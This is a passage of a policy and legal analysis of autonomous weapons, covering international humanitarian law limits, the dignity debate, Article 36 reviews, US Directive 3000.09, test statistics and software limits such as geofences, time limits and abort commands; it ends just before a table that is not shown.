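The limit does not guarantee that a target is lawful, since destroying an enemy tank that is already a wreck may offer no military advantage. It also prevents some militarily useful attacks. If the enemy moves missiles in hired civilian lorries, a pilot may lawfully attack a lorry while it carries them, but nobody could send an autonomous weapon to look for such lorries. An armed force fighting irregulars in pickup trucks would find few targets that the limit allows. Earlier negotiating drafts contained the limit, but the 2026 draft omits it.

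### Why people are harder to target than objects

An enemy soldier is not always a lawful target. Attackers must spare soldiers who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. Whether a soldier or civilian is protected at a given moment depends on conduct, intention and circumstances, and may change within seconds.

A target profile can't capture most of this, and the person who launches the weapon can't supply what is missing without knowing whom it will find. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

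Surrender has no agreed signal. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to talk, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may move much like one about to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards enemy lines looking for a medic.

Civilian status can depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a military base to sell them for personal gain keeps civilian protection, but someone who steals them to help the other side loses it for as long as the theft lasts. The ICRC's guidance for such cases is to consider whether the act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether its purpose is to help one side against the other. The philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*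 that these are guidelines and not rules, because someone has to interpret the situation at every step.

IHL forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm of autonomous weapons that can't recognise the wounded or the surrendering would keep striking people who were out of the fight, and the ICRC argues that this could break the rule even if nobody had ordered a massacre.

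The strength of this argument depends on what the weapon has to recognise. Heyns (2013), in the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council, doubted that robots could establish whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering. Image-recognition programs have improved greatly since then, and one may learn to recognise raised hands reliably. But a thief's motive may not be visible in any image. The argument is therefore most convincing where fighters and civilians mix, and less so in areas civilians cannot enter.

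### The argument from dignity

Better sensors would not answer the argument from dignity, which applies even if the machine never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Heyns asked whether it is acceptable for a machine to decide to kill anyone, enemy fighters included, and held that if it is not, no level of technical competence can make up for it. Pieced together from Asaro and Heyns, the argument runs roughly like this:

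1. The law does more than sort people into combatants and civilians. It requires whoever kills to consider the lives at stake and whether there is sufficient reason to take them.
2. Only someone who can grasp what it is to take a life, and who can answer for doing so, is able to give them that consideration.
3. A commander may pass the authority to kill to another such person, and then has a duty to oversee that person.
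4. A machine grasps nothing of the kind and can't answer for anything, so nobody can pass the authority to it.
5. When a machine makes the decision, the killing is therefore arbitrary, however accurate the machine is.

Asaro supports the first two steps with a comparison to a court. A defendant has a right to question a rule, and how the court applies it, before people who can understand the objection. Replacing the judge with a program would remove that right even if the program made fewer mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because nobody on a battlefield gets a hearing. Heyns adds that soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law does not demand, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it.

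Asaro and Heyns differ on how closely a human decision must be tied to each death. Asaro requires an informed decision about the particular lives in each use of force. Heyns writes that "a human being somewhere" has to decide to initiate lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. A commander who sends munitions into a valley, expecting them to kill three vehicle crews, has arguably done what Heyns asks, but Asaro would say that nobody considered those particular crews.

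The argument that machines must never take the decision to kill also fits poorly with the ICRC's line. The ICRC would ban a gun that a person's presence triggers, but would allow a munition that finds and destroys a crewed vehicle, such as a launcher. In both cases, people die without anyone having picked them out. It may be worse for a weapon to search for a human body, and Human Rights Watch does object to machines that reduce people to data points, but the munition is still wrong if machines must never take the decision to kill. The practical argument supports the ICRC's line better, because a soldier's legal status can change while a launcher's is stable. It still doesn't fully support the line, because the launcher's crew have no way to surrender to a munition.

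Critics also object that many lawful weapons kill without regard for the person. A shell kills whoever is in the trench, and the gunner may never see them. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner, or the officer who gave the order, chose this trench at this moment and could consider the people in it. The landmine is a closer counterpart to the autonomous weapon, and Heyns counts the missing human decision among the reasons states banned mines. The answer based on the gunner's or officer's choice works for aimed fire, but less well for a long barrage over a wide area, where the gunner may know no more about the victims than a commander who launches loitering munitions.

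*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) cites Birnbacher and Pop among other critics who doubt that dignity should carry so much weight. The American lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman treated the objection to removing the human agent as a moral principle that one either accepts or does not. Asaro replied that the principle is already implicit in the law, which tells people to weigh, judge and take care. That wording shows that lawmakers assumed human judges, but not that they meant to exclude anything else.

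### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software in the weapon that would check each intended attack against rules drawn from international humanitarian law and the mission's orders, and block any they prohibit. Because the weapon can be sacrificed, it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot.

Heyns took seriously the possibility that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war better than soldiers, while recommending that states suspend work on them. Robots would not rape or act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. A robot could move closer to a person it could not identify and fire only if that person fired at it. It could also leave a digital record for investigators. If robots did comply better, armed forces might even have a duty to use them.

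However, a governor can block only what it detects. To stop an attack on someone who is surrendering, it has to recognise surrender, which, according to the practical argument, the weapon can't do reliably. Lack of emotion also has drawbacks. As Heyns notes, a robot would not torture civilians unless someone programmed it to, but then it would not refuse. He also warns that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, so more people might die overall even if each war killed fewer.

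Asaro replies that if a program can tell civilians from combatants better than a soldier can, the army should give the soldier its advice and leave the decision with the soldier. Remote control already keeps the soldier out of danger, which removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes. This argument is persuasive when there is time to decide and a working radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the army has to give up the attack or use another weapon, which may be less discriminating.

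Arkin's governor was a proposal, and Asaro wrote in 2012 that the technology to outperform soldiers did not exist. Even if it now exists for some tasks, a system's success at distinguishing missiles from airliners would be little evidence that it could tell fighters from farmers.

### Is existing law enough?

In an article that Heyns cites, the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied to the first calls for a ban by arguing that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. The law already forbids weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and Schmitt saw no legal reason to ban those that can. Several states take a similar view.

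The ICRC concedes that a rigorous legal review should already lead states to many of the limits it proposes. But states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and a ban on whatever can't be used lawfully leaves developers unsure which designs are prohibited. In its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the ICRC made a related complaint that the prohibition proposed in an earlier text from the expert group took too little account of ethics.

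States have also banned weapons that soldiers could sometimes have used lawfully. They restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. Most states judged that these measures did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban mines that a person sets off. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal.

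Schmitt's objection is stronger against the predictability ban than against the anti-personnel ban, because the predictability ban largely restates the rule on indiscriminate weapons. Its main effect would be that developers know in advance what they have to be able to show. The anti-personnel ban would forbid some attacks that are lawful today, but applying it would be easier for states than debating each weapon separately.

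### Would a ban bind only those who obey it?

Mines also illustrate the worry that law-abiding states would disarm while others did not. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. Heyns expected that armed groups would be less likely than states to follow rules on autonomous weapons.

Even an incomplete ban can change behaviour. Asaro argues that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions made it harder for companies to produce those weapons at a profit and for armies to use them without repercussions. The number of mine victims has fallen greatly since the 1997 treaty. A state that renounced anti-personnel autonomous weapons would still have all its other means of fighting an enemy who kept them.

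Bans tend to work best when they come early. The ICRC cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. States adopted both before anyone had fielded the weapons, so no army had to give up something it relied on. Human Rights Watch's *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016) also drew on past disarmament to urge a ban on autonomous weapons before they reached arsenals. The ICRC was still pressing for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

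Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than blinding lasers, though. It may take little more than a new target profile to make an anti-vehicle munition attack people, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. Heyns also warned that restricting the technology would be difficult because so many of its components have other uses. A ban could still influence what companies sell and what armies train for, but it could not assure a state that its enemy had not loaded the banned profile.

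### A sentry gun and the air-defence mission

Heyns described guard robots made by the South Korean company Samsung Techwin and deployed in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The robots detected targets with infrared sensors. People operated them at the time, but they also had an automatic mode.

The wording that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 would cover that mode. It prohibits autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The same gun would be outside the ban if it could fire only when a person chose to fire. Because the wording covers design as well as use, the manufacturer would have to leave out the automatic mode, and a promise never to switch it on would not be enough.

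The predictability ban might not stop such a gun, which stays in one place, on ground its users know, and looks for a simple pattern. If fences keep civilians out, a commander can reasonably predict that it will fire only at soldiers, but not whether a soldier will be attacking, crossing over to surrender or crawling away wounded. A gun that only returns fire is harder to judge, and Heyns thought it might comply with the law on a traditional battlefield. Its maker might argue that the profile represents a firing rifle and not the person holding it, although the person's presence still sets off the gun.

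The anti-personnel ban would allow the loitering munitions because their profile describes a vehicle, even though they will kill its crew. It might not allow them if the developer treated people standing around a vehicle as evidence of a match, and it would certainly prohibit them if someone loaded a new profile to pursue the crew on foot. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature allows attacks on the air-defence vehicles, but would not let the commander add the hired lorries that bring them spare missiles.

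Predictability is the main obstacle for this mission. According to the ICRC, sending an autonomous weapon after a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. If the developer knows that crane lorries sometimes match the launcher profile, a six-hour search over 900 square kilometres of busy roads is unlawful on this reading, while a twenty-minute search over a valley with an empty road may be acceptable. If the developer can't say which other vehicles might match the profile, even the valley search is indiscriminate, because the commander doesn't know what else could trigger a strike.

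## Reviewing and testing a weapon before it is fielded

A commander can know that crane lorries sometimes match the launcher profile only if somebody has already discovered and recorded it. The legal review should produce that knowledge before the weapon reaches a unit, and so should testing, in which engineers and soldiers measure what the weapon does. For some autonomous weapons, the United States adds a policy review by senior officials. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that all three draw on the same evidence, so poor test data weakens each of them.

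### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international rule that applies to that state. The duty covers study, development, acquisition and adoption, so a party that buys a munition abroad must review it even if the seller's government has already done so. The two reviews may reach different answers if the states have joined different treaties.

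Most states, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review the legality of new weapons. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties. The ICRC says the duty arguably applies to every state. The lawyer Michael Meier explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that the Pentagon disagrees because it sees too little state practice, and too little sign that states feel legally obliged, to make the duty customary law. The Pentagon has nevertheless reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that states' promise not to use unlawful weapons implies some responsibility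 to find out which weapons are unlawful.

Few states are known to review new weapons systematically. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the number with a formal review mechanism at fewer than 20. Its compendium of national procedures covers nine states, based on answers to a questionnaire: the United States, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and six other European countries, including Germany and Norway.

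Reviews of particular weapons are harder to find. Article 36 does not require states to publish them, and in 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on its policy review of any particular weapon. An enemy could learn from an honest review which vehicles the weapon confuses and how to fool it, and the review may also contain a manufacturer's trade secrets. These are reasonable grounds for keeping test results secret, but secrecy also protects a state that did a poor review or none. The organisation Article 36 reported in 2016 that campaigners and a few states doubted whether better national reviews were the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. One reason for doubt is that each state applies the law as it understands it, so a government that considers a six-hour search of busy roads lawful will approve a weapon built to carry it out.

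### From request to conditions

The treaty prescribes no procedure. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*, serving military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out Britain's reviews. In the United States, the armed service that wants the weapon has it reviewed by a senior attorney designated by its judge advocate general, the service's chief uniformed lawyer. Army rules call for a review early in acquisition and a final one before fielding.

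American reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category. For the loitering munitions in the invented mission, the questions about suffering and prohibited categories are easy, since the munition carries an ordinary explosive warhead and attacks vehicles. Whether it is indiscriminate depends on what it strikes besides launchers, which a lawyer can't work out from a sales brochure. To answer that, the reviewer would need the developer to supply at least:

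- the target profile, and how close a match triggers an attack;
- the origin of the training images, and which vehicles, seasons and landscapes they leave out;
- the number of trials and false matches for each kind of civilian vehicle;
- what the munition does when a sensor fails, the link drops or it meets a decoy;
- the exact software version that produced these results.

Article 36 binds states, not companies, so a government that wants this material should require it in the purchase contract, because it is much harder to get afterwards.

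The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows a reviewer to approve a weapon for some uses and not others. A reviewer might approve the munitions only for daylight searches of up to thirty minutes, on roads that crane lorries do not use. McKee and Colclough add that US attorneys also examine how the forces plan to use a weapon, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement to keep that use lawful. Such conditions have to reach the manual, the training course or the weapon's software, because the commander may never see the review. They also have to include figures, because a commander told to "avoid significant civilian traffic" must guess how many lorries count as significant.

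A favourable legal opinion establishes only that the forces could use the weapon lawfully in some way. Other officials decide whether it should enter service.

### Who signs in the United States

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published text of Directive 3000.09, requires two approvals for an autonomous weapon unless an exemption applies. Three named senior officials must all agree to each approval.

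| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Tests, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
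| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Law | A preliminary legal review exists | The legal review is complete |
| Later changes | No separate check | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |

Before development, officials must also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend, and that if it cannot, it will stop or prompt them for more input.

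Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they still need a legal review and testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects, as the Phalanx naval gun does;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by targeting objects;
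- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling their electronics.

The loitering munitions fit none of these, because they search for vehicles to attack. The directive is less clear about a drone that can either follow a marked vehicle or search for its own. Its text says that weapons with both modes need approval, but its flow chart requires none if officials intend to use the weapon only as a semi-autonomous one. A programme office in a hurry could rely on the chart and leave the search mode installed. This is harder to hide because acquisition guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon beyond the exemption without the senior approval.

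In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials in the table can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or specify when a waiver expires. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a weapon fielded under one should still undergo both. A legislative provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and the expected duration.

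### The overdue revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as in force on 23 September, and no replacement was public by early December. The 2023 approvals and exemptions are therefore still the ones to go by, though the Pentagon could have changed its practice without publishing anything.

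The order may change less than its tone suggests. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the three-part test of human control and helped write the 2023 policy, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the revision should state that software commanding a group of munitions can itself be an autonomous weapon. Congress may also intervene, since LawAI reports that drafts of the 2027 defence bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

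The Pentagon has fewer people to check tests and more deadlines to meet. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The armed services run most tests themselves. The office provides an independent check by setting standards for realistic testing, approving the test plans of major programmes and judging whether the results are good enough.

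Two months later Hegseth set the end of 2027 as the target for American dominance in small drones. In November 2026 he issued a corrected memo on buying counter-drone weapons, which *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes as an attempt to reform lengthy approvals. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command's planners must discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026, and if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

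None of this repeals the review requirements. Meier worries that when lower-level units buy their own drones, a weapon may reach the battlefield without being sent for review. Testing is also at risk of being cut short, because it comes late in a programme and gets only the time left before a fixed delivery date. The June order called for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, which would help if there are enough testers to apply them.

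### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers fly the munition past 300 civilian lorries and it never mistakes one for a launcher. The true rate of false matches, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A munition with a higher rate would make at least one false match in more than 95% of such tests, so the testers can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate.

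If no trial produces a false match, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the false-match rate. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a false match. A single false match in the original 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% rate of false matches is good enough depends on how many civilian vehicles the weapon is likely to meet, and a reviewer can't sensibly approve a rate without knowing that number. If the munitions examine 200 lorries during the six-hour search of 900 square kilometres, a 1% rate would produce two false matches on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. At 0.1%, that chance would still be 18%. If two lorries stray into the small valley during the twenty-minute search, the chance is only 2% even at the 1% rate. The directive sets no figure, but requires "acceptable levels"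 of unintended attacks, consistent with completing the mission, and leaves senior research officials to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 trials are independent. If the testers flew past the same ten lorries thirty times each, and each lorry produced the same result every time, they effectively ran ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. The calculation also fails if engineers adjusted the match threshold until those lorries were no longer mistaken for launchers, because the test then measures how well they fitted the threshold to the sample. A munition that recognised nothing would pass the test, so the testers have to report how many real launchers it found at the same setting.

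### When the battlefield differs from the range

Even 3,000 honest trials measure a munition's error rate only for the kind of traffic, ground and weather in which they took place. Suppose 1% of the lorries on the test range carry cranes, and the munition mistakes half of those for launchers but never errs on other lorries. Its overall rate is 0.5%, so it has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a false match. If it did, the testers would report an upper bound of 1%, which would be correct for the range. But in a district rebuilding after an earlier battle, where one lorry in five carries a crane, the rate would be 10%.

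Testing crane lorries separately would expose the fault within a few trials, so counts for each kind of vehicle are more useful than one overall figure. But someone has to think of testing crane lorries first. Snow may hide the outline of a cab, and summer heat may make a parked lorry look like a vehicle with its engine running. Trials in May don't show how often the weapon would make mistakes in either condition.

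Enemy deception makes test statistics even less reliable, because the enemy chooses what the sensors see. The directive calls for tests against an enemy who adapts, and a team that tries to fool the munition can find weaknesses. If the team finds none, testers still can't calculate how often the munition would be fooled in combat, since the real enemy may try something else. An enemy who learned how the munition picks its targets could also make civilian lorries look like launchers, to use up the munitions and then blame the attacker.

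Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable and can point to possible faults in trained classifiers. If a simulated crane lorry triggers an attack, that is a good reason to test a real one. A clean result shows only that the munition copes with the simulator's lorries, and live trials are needed to show how closely those resemble real ones. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, told the Geneva expert group in March that realistic simulations can indicate behaviour only for simpler, deterministic weapons. The campaign is right about clean results, but its claim is too sweeping if it means that simulation has no use for trained classifiers. SIPRI (2015) argued that the technical and financial demands of such assessments gave states a strong incentive to cooperate and share information, which would help smaller armed forces that buy weapons they can't afford to test thoroughly.

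### When a retrained weapon needs another review

At a US symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that the other side's sensors no longer recognise them. Engineers might retrain the software within hours. McKee and Colclough say the Army's centralised legal reviews cannot keep up.

Suppose the air-defence crews also cover their launchers in tyres, and the developer retrains the munition on pictures of the covered launchers. The warhead, mission and intended targets stay the same, but the munition may now be more likely to mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a launcher. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to a dataset can significantly shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

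American rules differ on whether a modified weapon needs a new review. McKee and Colclough report that one Pentagon directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Under the Army's regulation, a modification by soldiers invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The use has not changed here, but nobody will know whether the effects have until someone tests the new version. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Tyres are a new countermeasure, but officials could disagree about whether they are a substantial one. The directive is stricter about testing and calls for a check that critical safety features still work after any change made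 since the initial operational tests.

If every update had to go back to headquarters for review, troops waiting for approval would have a munition that can't detect the enemy, and some would probably install the update anyway. Letting every update through is no better, because twenty small changes, none of them substantial on its own, can add up to a weapon that no reviewer approved.

Meier would let military lawyers nearer the front do the reviews, with help from the central office. McKee and Colclough suggest, among other options, that headquarters review the basic weapon and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications. Either change would shorten the wait for a review. However, a lawyer in the field can't judge a retrained classifier without test results, and may be advising the commander who wants the weapon back in use by morning. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational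 advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers could catch a bad design early, but the companies would decide when to consult them, so somebody outside the company would still need the power to refuse approval.

The most workable approach is to set limits on later changes in the original review. Lawyers in the theatre of operations could accept a retrained version if it attacks the same vehicles in the same kind of terrain and does no worse than the old version on a large stored set of recordings, which includes crane lorries and, now, lorries carrying tyres. A decision to add supply lorries to the target profile, or to move from farmland to a town, would go back to headquarters. The engineers must not train on the stored recordings, and testers need to add new ones.

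Frequent updates also make a clean test result weaker evidence. A version with a false-match rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a false match. If a developer produces twenty such versions and tests each on 300 new lorries, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two in three. A reviewer who sees only the version that passed would overestimate its accuracy, so the developer should have to report the failures as well.

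### Signs of a weak review

Those allowed to read a review, such as an inspector, an allied government or the commander about to rely on it, do not need engineering expertise to spot problems.

- The review names the munition but not the software version or target profile, so nobody can tell whether it still applies after an update.
- It gives a single accuracy figure, with no count of false matches for each kind of civilian vehicle.
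- Every test result comes from the company selling the weapon, and government testers have repeated none of them.
- The trials took place in one season and one landscape, but the approval covers all of them.
- It counts on the operator to catch mistakes, although nobody has measured how often operators do so in the seconds available.
- The lawyers finished it after the state had signed the production contract, when a refusal would have been expensive.
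- It lists no known failures. For a trained classifier, that more likely means that the testers did not look hard enough than that there were none to find.

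## Building limits into the software

A legal review may approve the loitering munitions only for searches of up to thirty minutes, but that condition alone does not stop a munition that can search for an hour from exceeding the limit. The developer can enforce the limit in software by making the munition disarm itself after thirty minutes, even if nobody remembers the rule. Such limits matter more when nobody has to approve each strike, and Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop.

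A munition's software can act only on what it can measure. It has a clock, an estimate of the munition's position and a score for how closely an object matches the target profile, but nothing that measures whether a lorry is civilian.

### Limits on where, when and what to attack

A boundary forbids strikes outside an area drawn on a map. The program compares the target's estimated position with the line and blocks any attack beyond it. If the estimate is wrong, the munition could strike outside the valley while recording the strike as inside. The developer can allow for ordinary errors by adding a margin, but this shrinks the area in which the munition is allowed to strike. If the six-square-kilometre valley measures two kilometres by three, a 200-metre margin on every side leaves about 4.2 square kilometres, or 69% of the valley. A failure would show up as a crater outside the line, or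 as a mismatch between the munition's recorded track and an independent one.

A time limit is among the most dependable limits because it needs little more than a working clock. It caps how old the commander's information can be when the weapon strikes, but even five-minute-old information could be out of date. A strike recorded after the deadline would reveal a fault.

Permitted target profiles restrict the kind of object that the munition may attack. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that American designers have long combined such a library of approved targets with limits on search area and duration. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979, released a torpedo at submarines and ignored surface ships. There was nothing civilian under water that it could mistake for a submarine, and friendly submarines knew where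 the minefields were. On a road, the library only prevents attacks on objects that don't match it. It would not protect the crane lorry, which does match, and the error may go undiscovered until someone examines the wreck.

LOCAAS, a small American flying weapon much like the invented munitions, had all three limits. Engineers developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy whatever matched its target library. Its tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought that, even with these limits, the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in longer searches over larger areas. A radio link would have allowed a person to check targets, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

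A list of protected sites prevents a munition from attacking near hospitals, schools or monuments. It protects only the places on the list, and only if the margin around them is wide enough for the warhead's effects. If doctors opened a field clinic in a barn after the list was last updated, the munition could strike beside it and its own records would show nothing wrong. To find the error, someone would have to compare the strike with newer information from outside the munition.

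A minimum confidence level blocks an attack unless the match score reaches it. The chance that the object is a launcher depends on the traffic as well as the score, though the score is easily mistaken for that chance. Suppose that at the chosen level the munition matches 90% of launchers and 1% of lorries. In the valley, with four launchers and two stray lorries, it would make 3.6 correct matches and 0.02 false ones on average, so about one match in 180 would be false. At the same level, over 900 square kilometres with four launchers and 200 lorries, it would make two false matches for every 3.6 correct ones, so more than a third of its matches would be false. Investigators could detect a badly chosen minimum by comparing recorded scores with what the munitions hit.

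### Limits on how many attacks, and how they end

A cap on attacks is simple for one loitering munition, which can strike only once, but harder for a group. If a commander launches six munitions with a shared cap of three strikes, the munitions have to keep a common count by radio. If the radio fails, two munitions might each count their own strike as the third, and a fourth strike would make the failure obvious. A cautious design prevents a munition from striking when it can't confirm the count, but it is simpler to launch only three.

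CSIS would count software that commands the group as a weapon in its own right. If such software is used, the cap has to apply to it as well as to each munition, because a munition by itself cannot count the others' attacks.

An abort command lets a person stop an attack, but it requires a working communications link and enough time. Without them, a munition may continue its dive after the order to stop. Self-deactivation ends an attack without an order, but if the munition's mechanism fails, it may lie live in a field after the time limit. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, so a munition that nobody can recall could still have met it.

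A lock on mission settings keeps the area, targets and cap from changing after launch. The same draft said that a weapon must not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, but negotiators later deleted this requirement. For the lock to work, the munition must accept commands only from authorised people, and its learned components must have no access to the settings. Officials can detect a failure by comparing the approved settings with those in the munition's records. A complete lock would prevent a commander who notices refugees on the road from shrinking the search area, so it is safer to let people tighten a limit during the flight but never loosen it.

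Most of these failures would be hard to prove without records, although records don't block anything themselves. They should cover the software version, every setting and command, and every match, including those where the program blocked an attack. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it has to transmit the record first. A jammed link leaves a gap in the record, which numbered entries make visible. Records can also protect the people involved. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) ties accountability to whether people can prove that they met their duties of control, and a commander without a log would struggle to prove this.

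### Rules that warship crews write in advance

The Aegis combat system, which joins radar, computers and missiles on American warships, has let crews set engagement rules in advance since the 1980s. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, describes the process. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region. Operators then write if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", and enter them at a console. The conditions concern an object's position, course, speed and identity, its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, explains that the statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". Aegis can go from detecting a missile to launching an interceptor without further input. The crew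 should update the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

Navy crews normally interrupt this sequence before the last step by writing the statements so that a person must approve the engagement. A keyed switch, the Fire Inhibit Switch, can also disable the missile launchers whatever the software does. The captain holds the authority to fire and may delegate part of it to a tactical action officer. According to a Navy course slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Battle Orders*, captains should put in writing how much latitude that officer has to release weapons.

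Montgomery found two explanations for this caution in interviews with Aegis operators. The operators regarded the decision to kill as the captain's, and they did not trust the system enough to let it fire on its own. They distrusted it partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interact, and partly because they knew that a radar can report objects that are not there, especially near a cluttered coast.

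Montgomery thinks this caution could lead to the loss of a ship. The paper opens with an invented attack on a destroyer whose crew has less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles, while the system is waiting for a person's permission. That is a serious argument for automatic self-defence at sea, but it has little force for munitions searching for launchers. If one of those waits or gives up, the attacker usually misses a target rather than losing a ship.

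In Montgomery's other case, the Patriot, a sound rule to shoot down incoming missiles failed because of bad information. The US Army ran this land-based air-defence system in automatic mode during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over thirty days, it engaged nine ballistic missiles in skies that also held some 41,000 coalition flights, and there were three friendly-fire incidents, two of which caused coalition casualties. The Patriot's radar had misidentified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, so no rewording of the rule would have protected their pilots.

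### Who may set, change or override a limit

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has an explicit domain of use, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and stays within it.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits.
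- The people responsible have the ability and the authority to control the system.
- Every action of the system links to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

They illustrated the properties with automated cars and AI-based hiring, but the same difficulties arise with weapons. For example, a munition can search a town even if it ought not to. The commander and the classifier have incompatible representations of a launcher if the commander thinks of it as a vehicle that fires missiles and the classifier responds to a long box on a roof.

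The property about authority is the most useful for deciding who should control software limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the principle that a person's authority should not exceed their ability, and their responsibility should not exceed their authority. It would be unfair to hold an operator who can only stop the munitions responsible for a boundary that the commander drew. A commander also shouldn't have the power to lower the minimum match score without knowing how many more lorries would then match.

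The table applies this to the valley search, with a radio link added so that the operator can stop the munitions. "State authority" means the officials who approve the weapon after its legal review and tests. The values are examples, since the commander chooses the actual ones during planning.

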